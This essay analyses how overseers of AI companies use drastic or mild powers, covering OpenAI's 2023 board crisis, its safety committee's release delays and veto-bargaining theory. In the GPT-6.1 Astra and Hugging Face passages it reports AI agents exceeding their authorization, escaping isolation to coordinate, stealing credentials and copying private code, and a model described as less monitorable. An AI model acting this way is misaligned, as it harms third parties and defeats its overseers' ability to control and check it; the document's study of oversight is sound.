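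A second explanation is poor execution. The board gave its largest investor a few minutes' notice and gave the public no examples to support its stated reason. It chose Murati as interim chief executive, and three days later she was calling for Altman's return. Her testimony is the best evidence that poor execution mattered. *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, from the news summary site Particle.news, reports that she distrusted Altman but backed his return because she believed OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Since she already doubted his honesty, the board needed to convince her that the company would survive without him.

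The board might have held out if it had first secured Murati's support, spoken to Microsoft and prepared a fuller explanation. But anyone it told in advance could have warned Altman. Secrecy protected the decision until the board announced it, but left the board with few allies afterwards.

The third explanation is that staff and investors held the real power. Altman has said much the same. California Insider reported on a podcast interview, which came up at the trial, in which he said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure. Microsoft's offer greatly strengthened the employees' position, because they could threaten to leave without risking unemployment. If the power of staff and investors settled the outcome, better preparation would have achieved little.

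Employees and investors who could defeat Altman's dismissal might still have tolerated a smaller measure. The staff's threat to resign together was itself an all-or-nothing power, and carrying it out would have wrecked the company they worked for. It is hard to imagine 700 people making that threat over a three-week delay, or over a rule that safety staff report directly to the board. But if Altman had ignored a smaller measure, the board's next step would have been a dismissal that it could not sustain.

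The power of the staff and investors best explains why the board had to give in, and poor preparation helps explain why it had so little support by the third day. The evidence does not show that a better-prepared dismissal would have succeeded. It would help to know whether Altman had already resisted a smaller measure, since that would have given the directors better grounds for going straight to dismissal. It would also help to know whether employees would still have signed the letter after reading the evidence in Sutskever's memo. If many would have refused, the board's silence did more damage than the severity of its decision.

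### When overseers defeat their own purpose

Fried and Reiter see the 2023 dismissal as an example of a wider danger they call "Ben & Jerry's risk". They focus on what they call mission guardians, overseers who choose their own successors and can put a social mission ahead of investors' profits. Critics usually say that such overseers will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and the goodwill of founders and staff. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much.

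Fried and Reiter argue that investors can judge directors by profits and replace those who do badly. But a mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to reward guardians for achieving it, and nobody can vote the guardians out. Guardians may therefore harm investors without advancing the mission, or even while setting it back. Fried and Reiter call harm to both "double trouble", and they name the risk after the first company where they think it happened.

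When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board on which independent directors held nine of the eleven seats and chose their own successors. These directors were responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The board says that in 2008 its objections persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

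In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, at its board's urging and over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, which also sold the ice cream in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Politicians attacked Unilever, at least six American states told their pension funds to sell its securities, and several lawsuits followed. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, although it had also published disappointing results. In June 2022 Unilever gave the manufacturer permanent rights to sell the ice cream in both Israel and the territories, so the board's attempt to end sales in the territories made them harder to stop.

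Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company in 2025. The new parent imposed term limits that removed the chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

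Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Altman's dismissal endangered the investors, yet he stayed while most of the directors who had fired him left. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later founded competing companies. The Mendocino Voice reported that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it would dissolve her team, which worked on the risks of highly capable AI.

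Their remedy is a "kill switch", a right for a large supermajority of investors to remove the guardians. They take the idea from Anthropic, whose 2023 terms let a large supermajority of stockholders amend its trust. They expect the switch to work mostly as a deterrent. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that guardians who know investors strongly oppose a plan will probably back off. He and Reiter admit that the switch also makes guardians less able to protect the public, but they think investors would be unlikely to use it if humanity really were in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

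The evidence for the risk is thin. Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, and all the failures occurred at two of them. They concede that the OpenAI directors may have fired Altman for reasons unrelated to safety, which would make it harder to say that the directors defeated their own purpose. Some of the researchers who left might have done so anyway. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors failed to end the sales but later won a settlement in which Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. The company had also gone twenty years without an open conflict.

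The kill switch makes overseers more reluctant to use their powers, because they could lose office for angering investors. That would prevent some reckless decisions, along with some good ones that happened to be expensive. The switch is also an all-or-nothing power, since investors who object to a single decision would have to threaten the whole arrangement.

Smaller tools might reduce the risk without this drawback, because a mistaken delay does less damage than a mistaken dismissal. But slower measures can leave others time to get around them, as happened at Ben & Jerry's. When the company announced that it would not renew the licence, about 17 months remained on it. Within 11 months, Unilever had put the business outside the board's control.

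## Blocking a model release

An overseer can delay a model in private, and outsiders may never hear that the model was ready or that anyone objected to it. The public learns much sooner when a board dismisses a chief executive. The lack of announced vetoes is therefore weak evidence that overseers don't use this power. Sworn testimony and two models that OpenAI slowed or held back in 2026 provide better evidence, but this evidence covers almost no other developers.

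### What a block costs

There seems to be no public figure for the revenue OpenAI loses when a model comes out late. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plans, has said the products at stake are worth billions of dollars.

Investor pressure is easier to quantify. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and forecast one of the largest stock market launches ever. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that includes Whitmer, calculated that the OpenAI nonprofit's stake was worth between $190 billion and $221.5 billion at that valuation. A delay that took 1% off OpenAI's value would therefore cost the nonprofit about $2 billion on paper. In March 2026, the nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following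 year.

SSC members must disregard stockholders' losses, and because the nonprofit is a stockholder, the rule would seem to cover its loss too. But a member could easily see that loss as less grant money for the mission.

Rivals may also gain from a delay. In the summer of 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's planned open-source model, citing safety. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* noted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released its large model Kimi K2 hours earlier. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified that each company "feels it needs to be in this race" and so cannot stop to solve the safety problem, according to AIChief's *Sure is lucky that mentions of Grok's safety issues got limited*.

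Russell thought that some employees would like their companies to stop, so blocking a release would not necessarily hurt morale. But employees also have money at stake. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge's live coverage of the trial that Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist and a former safety researcher there, holds millions of dollars in company shares and has sold more than $10 million worth.

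Overseers also risk their own positions. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, and in November 2025 he was one of the SSC's four members. Blocking one model should be less risky for overseers than dismissing a CEO, because the company keeps its leaders and can keep selling its older models.

### Whitmer's prediction and Kolter's testimony

In November 2025, soon after the attorneys general settled with OpenAI, Whitmer said the SSC had real authority on paper, but he worried that its members might lack the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions. They were part-time volunteers with no permanent staff, and he expected the company and investors such as Microsoft to put great pressure on them.

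OpenAI's safety committee gained the power to delay launches in September 2024, when its role grew beyond making recommendations (Fortune, 2024). In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, confirmed that it could request delays until the company had met certain safety conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore had no way to check the committee's record in 2025.

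Kolter answered the question under oath six months later. Lopatto and Field reported his testimony that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain quotes more of the May 12, 2026 transcript. Kolter said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

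This testimony shows that release powers are sometimes used. It does not settle Whitmer's doubt that the committee would block a valuable product, because Kolter spoke only of delays. Two formal requests in the twenty months since the committee gained the power could be many or few, depending on how many models it reviewed and how many of those had serious faults, and neither number is public.

The testimony also suggests that OpenAI's overseers have mild tools as well as drastic ones. Asking for missing data is a very mild intervention, because it accuses nobody and the company can end the delay by answering. Members who would hesitate to halt a launch can still delay it this way, and by Kolter's account they did so more often than they made formal requests. His mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee routinely examines at least some models before release. That fits the stronger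 reading of its approval right, under which a release needs the committee's consent.

Kolter spoke of requesting delays in both the interview and the testimony, although the settlement lets the committee *require* measures up to and including a halt. The difference matters only if the company refuses a request. In a letter to Altman dated September 9, 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether the company or its board had rejected any of the committee's recommendations or failed to carry them out (Blumenthal, 2026).

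The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI fully accepts the committee's authority, even when a delay is expensive. It could also mean that the committee asks only for delays that management would have accepted anyway, in which case the committee adds little. Kolter was also describing his own committee, at a trial where OpenAI was defending its conduct. The most useful evidence would be a case where the committee delayed a model that management wanted to release.

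Kolter's two formal requests might include such a case, but he did not say which models they concerned, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. It is also unclear whether the requests came before or after Whitmer's prediction, and whether the committee has ever stopped a release outright. Not For Private Gain called the testimony encouraging and judged that OpenAI had complied with the settlement's term on mitigation and halts. It asked the company to supply the missing details in its first annual report on its mission, which was due around October 2026.

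### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security concerns among its researchers, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story in Newsday. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. A persistent model that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it that nobody has approved. OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", as quoted in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026).

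The available evidence suggests that management made the decision. Newsday's account credits the researchers and Jain and does not mention the SSC. This fits OpenAI's usual procedure, which leaves the decision to management unless the committee intervenes. The committee may have seen the same test results and agreed, or its questions may have prompted the decision, but no public evidence shows that it took part.

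Reports differed on whether the decision was final. Newsday called it a delay, Parks wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said only that the company had chosen not to release the model. Parks's description fits what followed, since GPT-6.1 Astra apparently never came out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17, and Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor. TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* likewise counts 75 days from the previous Astra release, on September 3.

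Customers therefore waited 50 days from the announcement for a different new version. According to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The loss from waiting was modest next to the billions in Whitmer's prediction. When a developer releases new versions every few weeks or months, blocking one of them causes little more than a delay. In the worked example, reducing the cost of a veto from 30 to 5 would lower the threshold for use from 0.30 to 0.05. The cost would not fall in this way if every later version shared the fault that the overseer objected to.

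Restraint by management is weak evidence about what an overseer would do, because a veto matters when management wants to go ahead, and in this case it did not. OpenAI held the model back when a release would have been awkward. It had just paused training of its most advanced models and disclosed that AI agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. In calmer times the same managers might decide differently, and nobody outside management would have to agree.

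The release of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month came closer to such a test. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and was expanding its safety tests. OpenAI said it also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks. It released the model on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful use.

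The SSC could have insisted on a longer delay for either of two reasons. OpenAI had intended to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Not For Private Gain pointed out shortly before the release that the framework did not yet include safeguards for such models. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI also disclosed that the model was "less monitorable", meaning that its misbehavior would be harder to detect. Perhaps the committee did insist on a delay, and the August slowdown was partly its doing, or perhaps it judged the new protections sufficient, so the release alone does not show that it saw an unacceptable risk and failed to act.

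The US government has been more willing to intervene openly. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). That month it also ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic spent the weekend fighting the order, according to The Verge. The order was drastic, but it was closer to a recall than to a veto on release because the models were already in use. A government does not lose sales when it restricts a model, and its officials do not have to face the developer's executives at board meetings. Its willingness to act fits the view that such commercial and personal pressures are much of what restrains a company's own overseers.

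### Releases that bypassed review

A veto is no use if nobody consults the overseer before releasing a model. OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review models before release. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, made a version of GPT-4 available to users in India before the board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but she thought the company needed "to set strong precedents" while the technology was becoming more powerful, as quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

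The facts about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, are in dispute. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. McCauley, the former director, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about its launch. Murati's allegation about a safety review appears to concern the same model. Schizer thought a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo would prove his facts, and the verdict did not settle them.

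In the Indian case, and in the case of GPT-4 Turbo if the allegation is true, the reviewers did not get to decide whether the model was released. Nobody had considered a veto and rejected it as too drastic, so a wider choice of milder measures would not have helped. The reviewers needed a rule that no model goes out without their recorded approval, and a way to enforce it on partners such as Microsoft as well as OpenAI's own executives. Safety staff would also need direct access to the reviewers, so that one executive's false statement could not remove a model from review.

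Both episodes predate the SSC, and the Deployment Safety Board was part of the company it was checking. No release is known to have bypassed the SSC. The risk of this is greater if the committee has a right to intervene but releases don't require its approval, because it must then learn of a release in time to stop it. If every release needs its approval, an executive who skips the committee breaks the contract between the nonprofit and the company.

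### Too little staff or too many shared directors

An overseer that reviews every release may still fail to act for reasons other than the size of its powers. For example, it may lack the people and information to notice faults. Lopatto and Field reported Kolter's testimony that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. These people work for the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to supporting its oversight, although the settlement obliges OpenAI to provide the staff and resources the nonprofit needs. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

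In July 2026, AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's own reports, describes many warnings that staff had missed or misjudged. One team saw agents exchanging messages in May but did not understand what it meant. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that they did not need to stop it. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

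A veto over releases could not have prevented this, because the harm occurred during testing. The SSC's wider authority over safety and security might have covered it, but only if the committee had known about the danger. The committee depends on reports from the company, whose own specialists had failed to see it. According to the argument about drastic powers, overseers will see a fault and decide to tolerate it. Here the committee more likely did not know about the fault, unless OpenAI had told it about the earlier warnings. Blumenthal asked when the committee learned of the breaches.

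Kolter's testimony also partly supports this explanation. A committee with its own analysts would probably have less need to ask for more data just before its final review. If the committee mainly lacks information, it may find smaller powers harder to use than a veto. An overseer can halt a release on a strong suspicion, but to order a fix it has to know what is broken, and to lift a condition on an approval it has to know whether the company has met it. In that case, extra powers would achieve little until the committee had staff who could examine the models. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the SSC, particularly if it could hire staff.

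The other possibility is that too many directors serve both the nonprofit and the company it oversees. In early September 2026, Kolter was the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. In late 2025, three of the SSC's four members sat on both boards. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. The SSC had proportionally fewer members with such ties than the full board, since D'Angelo was the only one of the six on the committee in late 2025. He heads Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.

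A veto has worse personal consequences for committee members who also hold seats at the company. This overlap is therefore more an explanation of one premise in the argument about drastic powers than an alternative to that argument. The direct remedy would be to appoint more committee members who have no seat at the company.

The committee formally asked for delays twice despite the overlap between the two boards, but those requests do not show what its members would do about a model on which much of a year's revenue depended. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether Kolter wanted to go further than the members who sit on both boards. Paul Christiano, like Kolter, has no vote on the company's board. If he joins the SSC and it then starts to impose longer or costlier delays, that would suggest that the overlap had made it less willing to do so, unless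 its staff or information had improved at the same time.

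## How a power that is never used can still have influence

In the threshold model, a developer that knew when its overseer would act stopped just short of that point. The overseer never used its veto, but without it the developer could have taken any risk it liked. Non-use, which counts as a sign of failure in the argument about drastic powers, may equally be a sign that a power works, because a developer that expects a veto will change its plans to avoid one.

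The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, and his book *Man and His Government* has a chapter on it. An anticipated reaction is a change someone makes because they expect an overseer to respond. For example, a developer might add a safeguard the week before a review or drop a risky feature at the design stage.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) distinguishes power from force. In its terms, an overseer has power when the developer gives way for fear of a sanction, and uses force when the developer does not give way and the overseer has to impose the sanction. According to the paper, a threat works only if the people under threat know what the other side wants, would mind the sanction more than giving way, and believe the threat is not idle.

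A threat is credible if the other side believes the overseer would carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling made credibility central to the study of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Threats to use drastic powers often lack credibility because using them would also hurt the overseer. Bachrach and Baratz gave an example from the early 1960s, when the United States wanted few countries to have their own nuclear weapons and President de Gaulle was building a French force. The obvious sanction was to withdraw American nuclear protection from Europe. That would have been a disaster for the United States as well, and its government never seriously considered it, so de Gaulle could continue building the force.

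An unused veto might resemble the one that stopped the developer at its threshold or the one that de Gaulle could ignore, depending mostly on how much its holder would lose by carrying out the threat.

### The take-it-or-leave-it model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. The official wants the largest budget and the voters want a moderate one. If the fallback is no money for schools, voters will approve a far larger budget than they would have chosen. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the official can get.

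An overseer with a veto is in the same position as the voters. Suppose the risk in a new model can range from 0 to 10. The developer wants 10. The overseer wants 2 and loses one point for each unit the risk is above or below that. If the overseer would lose 6 points by blocking the release, it will accept any risk up to 8, because approving a risk of 8 also loses it 6 points. The developer therefore proposes 8. If the overseer would lose only 1 point by blocking, it accepts nothing above 3, and the developer proposes 3.

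The burden of using a veto affects its influence even if nobody expects the overseer to use it. The overseer never uses its veto in either case, but the veto lowers the risk by 7 units when the burden is small and by 2 when it is large. If the burden is 8 or more, the developer can propose 10 and the veto has no influence.

Powers smaller than a veto can also have influence without being used. Suppose the overseer can order a fix that lowers the risk to 4, and giving the order adds 1 point to the overseer's loss. Its total loss from ordering the fix is 3, so it will no longer accept a risk above 5. The developer does better to propose a risk of 5 than to propose a higher one and be ordered down to 4.

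| Cost of blocking | Risk proposed if the overseer has only a veto | Risk proposed if it can also order the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 or more | 10 | 5 |

Being able to order a fix adds a great deal when a veto would have serious drawbacks, but nothing when it would have few. This assumes that the developer obeys the order. If it might not, the overseer needs a more severe sanction in reserve, which is the role of the sanction at the top of an enforcement pyramid.

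Romer and Rosenthal also found, in a result they called seemingly perverse, that most voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them. The schools then have some money even after a "no" vote, which makes it easier for voters to refuse the official's proposal. An overseer's veto likewise gains influence if blocking a model leaves the company with older models to sell and a quick way to submit a revised one.

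The model also predicts that a presidential veto is strong when the president wants to spend less than Congress and much weaker when the president wants to spend more, because a veto can stop a change but cannot force one. Research on the US budget supports this prediction, according to *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004). Similarly, an overseer that can only block releases can hold back a risky AI model but has much less leverage if it wants the company to hire more safety staff. The company can do nothing, unless the overseer makes the hiring a condition of approving something the company wants.

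### When the developer does not know the overseer's limit

If each side knows exactly what the other will accept, vetoes never happen. Real overseers do sometimes block proposals, and Cameron and McCarty attribute this to uncertainty, which leads the proposer to misjudge how much it can get.

Suppose the developer does not know whether its overseer would lose 1 point or 6 by blocking a release. An overseer that would lose 1 is resolute and will reject any risk above 3, while one that would lose 6 is reluctant and will accept a risk of 8. Suppose also that a blocked release is as bad for the developer as a release with a risk of 0. The developer can propose 3 and be sure of approval, or propose 8 and hope that the overseer is reluctant. Proposing 8 is the better bet if the chance that the overseer is resolute is below five in eight.

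If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the overseer is resolute, it proposes a risk level of 8, and a resolute overseer blocks it. If the developer thinks the chance is 70%, it proposes 3 and nobody blocks it. A reluctant overseer then gets the same low risk as a resolute one, purely because of its reputation. In this example, vetoes occur only when the developer doubts the overseer's resolve, so when an overseer has to block a release, it may be because the developer did not take its threats seriously.

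If the overseer announces its limit in advance, the developer has reason to discount the announcement, because a reluctant overseer could easily say the same thing and would gain by seeming resolute. Matthews (1989) showed in *Veto Threats* that such announcements can convey at most a little information.

In Matthews's model, the side with the veto speaks first, then the other side makes one proposal. Sometimes the talk has no effect. At most, it can reveal whether the speaker is ready to accept the proposer's favourite outcome. Some speakers want nearly the same thing as the proposer and gain nothing from a compromise, so they truthfully say they will agree. The rest threaten a veto, and the proposer offers a compromise. Some of them are bluffing, because they would accept the favourite outcome but prefer the compromise. Speakers veto only compromises, because the proposer asks for its favourite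 outcome only after hearing that the speaker will accept it.

By this reasoning, a safety committee could gain something by telling management that it had serious doubts about a release, but it could not expect management to believe a precise statement of how much risk it would accept.

### What presidents' threats win

American presidents' vetoes are the best record for testing these ideas. In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron counts 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, about 2% of the bills Congress passed. The rate rose as high as 20% for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress, but most vetoes concerned trivial matters. In June 1947 Harry Truman vetoed both the Taft-Hartley Act, which reshaped American labor law, and a bill for the relief of one child's guardian. Counting vetoes gives these two equal weight. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee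 had formally requested two delays has the same problem.

Cameron argues in *Veto Bargaining* (2000) that presidents use threats as well as vetoes to win concessions from a hostile Congress. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, tested how well the threats work. They traced 443 bills from the same period, leaving out minor ones, and found that presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them. Congress gave the president everything he had asked for on 10 of these, part of it on 63, and nothing on 33.

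Those numbers make threats look less effective than they were. The sample included every veto of a non-minor bill but only a fraction of the bills that presidents signed, and all 33 of the failed threats ended in a veto. The weighted figures, which correct for this, imply that only about one threat in ten won nothing. The study also left out threatened bills that never passed, so it missed any threat that stopped a bill.

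Congress might have changed some of these bills even without a veto threat. A later study, *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, addresses this by comparing provisions that drew a veto threat with similar ones that did not. It covers all the bills that passed under a veto threat between 1985 and 2016. About half of the threatened provisions did not make it into the final law, a far larger share than among the similar ones.

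Cameron and colleagues also tested a rival theory, in which a threat works because breaking a public promise would hurt the president. This could work in principle. In the example above, suppose an overseer would lose 6 points by blocking and has publicly pledged to reject any risk above 3. If breaking the pledge would lose it 5 points of reputation, approving a risk of 4 would lose it 7 points in total. It would rather block, so the developer proposes 3 instead of 8.

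But presidents rarely seem to be bound in this way. In an estimated 53% of the cases where they threatened a veto, they signed the bill after Congress had met only some of their objections. Their threats worked mainly because Congress was unsure what they would accept. This is encouraging for an AI overseer, since a threat can have influence even if the overseer might not carry it out.

Presidents are in a much stronger position than a board committee, though. Voters elect them for a fixed term, and the lawmakers they oppose cannot easily remove them. They can also make their threats in public, while the proceedings of OpenAI's safety committee are confidential. The presidential evidence shows that anticipated reactions can have a large effect, but the size of that effect at an AI company depends on what its managers believe about the people who oversee them.

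### Building a reputation

Using a power occasionally can shape those beliefs. Suppose the reluctant overseer, which loses 6 points by blocking, expects to review two models. The developer thinks the overseer is equally likely to be resolute or reluctant, and proposes a risk of 8 for the first model. The overseer loses 6 points whether it approves or blocks. But if it blocks and the developer concludes that it is resolute, the developer will propose a risk of 3 instead of 8 for the second model, and the overseer will lose 5 fewer points.

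The developer can also see this temptation. If every reluctant overseer blocked the first model, the developer would learn nothing from a veto and would propose 8 again. It becomes cautious once it thinks there is a five-in-eight chance that the overseer is resolute, and a veto can raise its estimate that far only if reluctant overseers let the first model through at least 40% of the time. Bluffing therefore works only if reluctant overseers do it sparingly, or if enough overseers are resolute to make a bluff plausible.

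Political scientists call it a strategic veto when a president rejects an acceptable bill to get a better one. The main danger is that no better bill arrives. Cameron found that Congress usually gave up on minor bills after a veto but often passed important ones again, commonly with real concessions. AI models resemble the important bills because a successor may follow a withheld model within weeks, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. An overseer that holds out for a safer model may therefore not have to wait long.

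A reputation is most useful to an overseer with many decisions ahead of it. Cameron and McCarty describe a "honeymoon" effect, in which Congress accommodates new presidents because they have the most to gain from an early veto. As the theory predicts, measures of congressional support for the president fell over the course of a presidency when different parties held the two branches. A new safety committee's first year might similarly be the best time for it to be strict.

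Repeated proposals help the side with the veto only if the proposer is unsure what that side will accept. When both sides know each other's preferences, a long series of proposals has the same outcome as a single one. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) show that under uncertainty, patient bargaining can remove most of the proposer's advantage, because the proposer cannot promise not to make a better offer later. They also find conditions under which the proposer keeps that advantage, so an overseer cannot count on getting better terms by waiting.

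A failed attempt to use a power can damage its holder's reputation. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to reinstate him, anyone at the company who had feared a dismissal learned that staff and investors could reverse one. If management overturned or ignored a veto, people would presumably learn that vetoes can be defeated too.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling also considered threats too drastic to be believed. During the Cold War, a government could hardly threaten credibly to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute. But it could raise the risk of a war that neither side wanted, for example by moving troops into a place where fighting might break out. The other side might believe in that risk even if it was sure that nobody would start a war on purpose. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

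The same device can help an overseer that would lose a lot by using its veto. If it would lose 10 points by blocking a model, the overseer would rather approve anything, and the developer knows this. To hold the developer to a risk of 5, the overseer would have to be willing to block a slightly riskier model, even though it would lose 7 points more than by approving it. Suppose it can instead start a process that has an even chance of ending in a block. On average, it would then lose 3.5 points more than by approving, which is half the extra loss from a certain veto. The process would still deter the developer, because an even chance of getting 10 or nothing is worth no more to it than a certain 5.

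The overseer still needs some reason to accept that loss of 3.5, such as a reputation to protect, but it gains a smaller and more believable threat. A committee might ask an outside laboratory to examine a model and publish the results before launch. The results might cause no trouble, or they might lead customers and officials to demand that the company stop. The committee could not control the outcome, so it should not start the review unless it could accept the worst one. Risking disaster is a poor tool for an overseer whose purpose is to prevent disasters, and Schelling's idea suits a dispute over a release better than one that could break up the company.

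### What a count of zero vetoes can tell us

Cameron and McCarty conclude that the number of vetoes does not show how strong the veto power is. In the take-it-or-leave-it example, there are no vetoes whether the overseer gets almost everything it wants or nothing. It is therefore a mistake to infer from a record without vetoes either that an overseer is weak or that it is effective.

A developer may have a clean record for reasons other than fear of the veto. Bachrach and Baratz imagined a sentry who orders a man to halt or be shot. The man stops because he is a trained soldier who always obeys sentries, and he would have stopped even if the sentry had been unarmed. Similarly, a developer that cares about safety for its own reasons may never provoke its overseer, whether or not the overseer has a veto.

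Anticipated reactions can also constrain the overseer. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass can get them all passed without having any power over Congress. Similarly, an overseer that asks only for what management will accept may never be refused, which is one possible reason Kolter met no pushback.

Even a veto can mislead, because those who made the proposal may have wanted it blocked. Congress sometimes passes a popular bill because it expects a veto and wants voters to blame the president. A developer's managers could similarly bring an eagerly awaited product to a committee they knew would object, so that the committee took the blame for withholding it.

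Cameron points out that nobody can measure the full effect of the presidential veto, because every president has had one. AI offers a little more variation, since OpenAI's safety committee gained the power to delay launches only in September 2024, and Anthropic's trust does not seem to have a comparable power. Comparing OpenAI's release plans before and after that date would be informative, although the company and its models changed in many other ways over the same period.

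Records of changes made before a review would be more direct evidence. If OpenAI's staff added tests or narrowed a launch because they expected the committee to object, the committee had influence even if it approved everything it saw. The stated reason matters, since staff may also make such changes on their own initiative. Companies seldom publish such records, but lawsuits sometimes make them public.

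Withdrawn plans are another possible sign that an unused veto has influence. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra fits the theory of anticipated reactions, but it fits ordinary caution by management just as well. A withdrawal would be stronger evidence if managers had already promised the model to customers and dropped it shortly before the committee was due to review it.

Researchers could also compare decisions an overseer can block with similar decisions it cannot block. Suppose an overseer must approve public releases but not the use of the same models inside the company. If the developer takes much more care over releases, even where the dangers are similar, the veto may be the reason. Fear of bad publicity might explain part of the difference, because outsiders notice a faulty product sooner than a faulty internal tool.

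The best evidence would come from a visible change in the overseer's willingness to use its veto. A stricter member might join the committee, or the committee might openly block a model for the first time. If the developer's next proposals were safer from the start and none were vetoed, its managers had probably adjusted to the decisions they now expected. Riskier proposals after a strict member left would be even stronger evidence, because the company's own growing caution could not explain them.

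## The enforcement pyramid

A developer has little reason to obey an order to correct a fault if nothing worse happens when it ignores the order. Responsive regulation, a theory of how to make such orders effective, holds that a regulator should base its response on a company's conduct, starting with persuasion and escalating if that fails. The possible responses form an enforcement pyramid, with mild, frequently used ones at the base and drastic, rarely used ones at the top.

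The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite introduced the pyramid in *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), a book on coal mine safety. He developed it with Ian Ayres, a legal scholar and economist, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which they hoped would end a long dispute between people who thought companies obey only under threat and people who thought persuasion works. The argument for giving AI overseers less drastic powers draws on half of their theory, but the other half is a case for keeping the most drastic one.

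### Climbing up and stepping down

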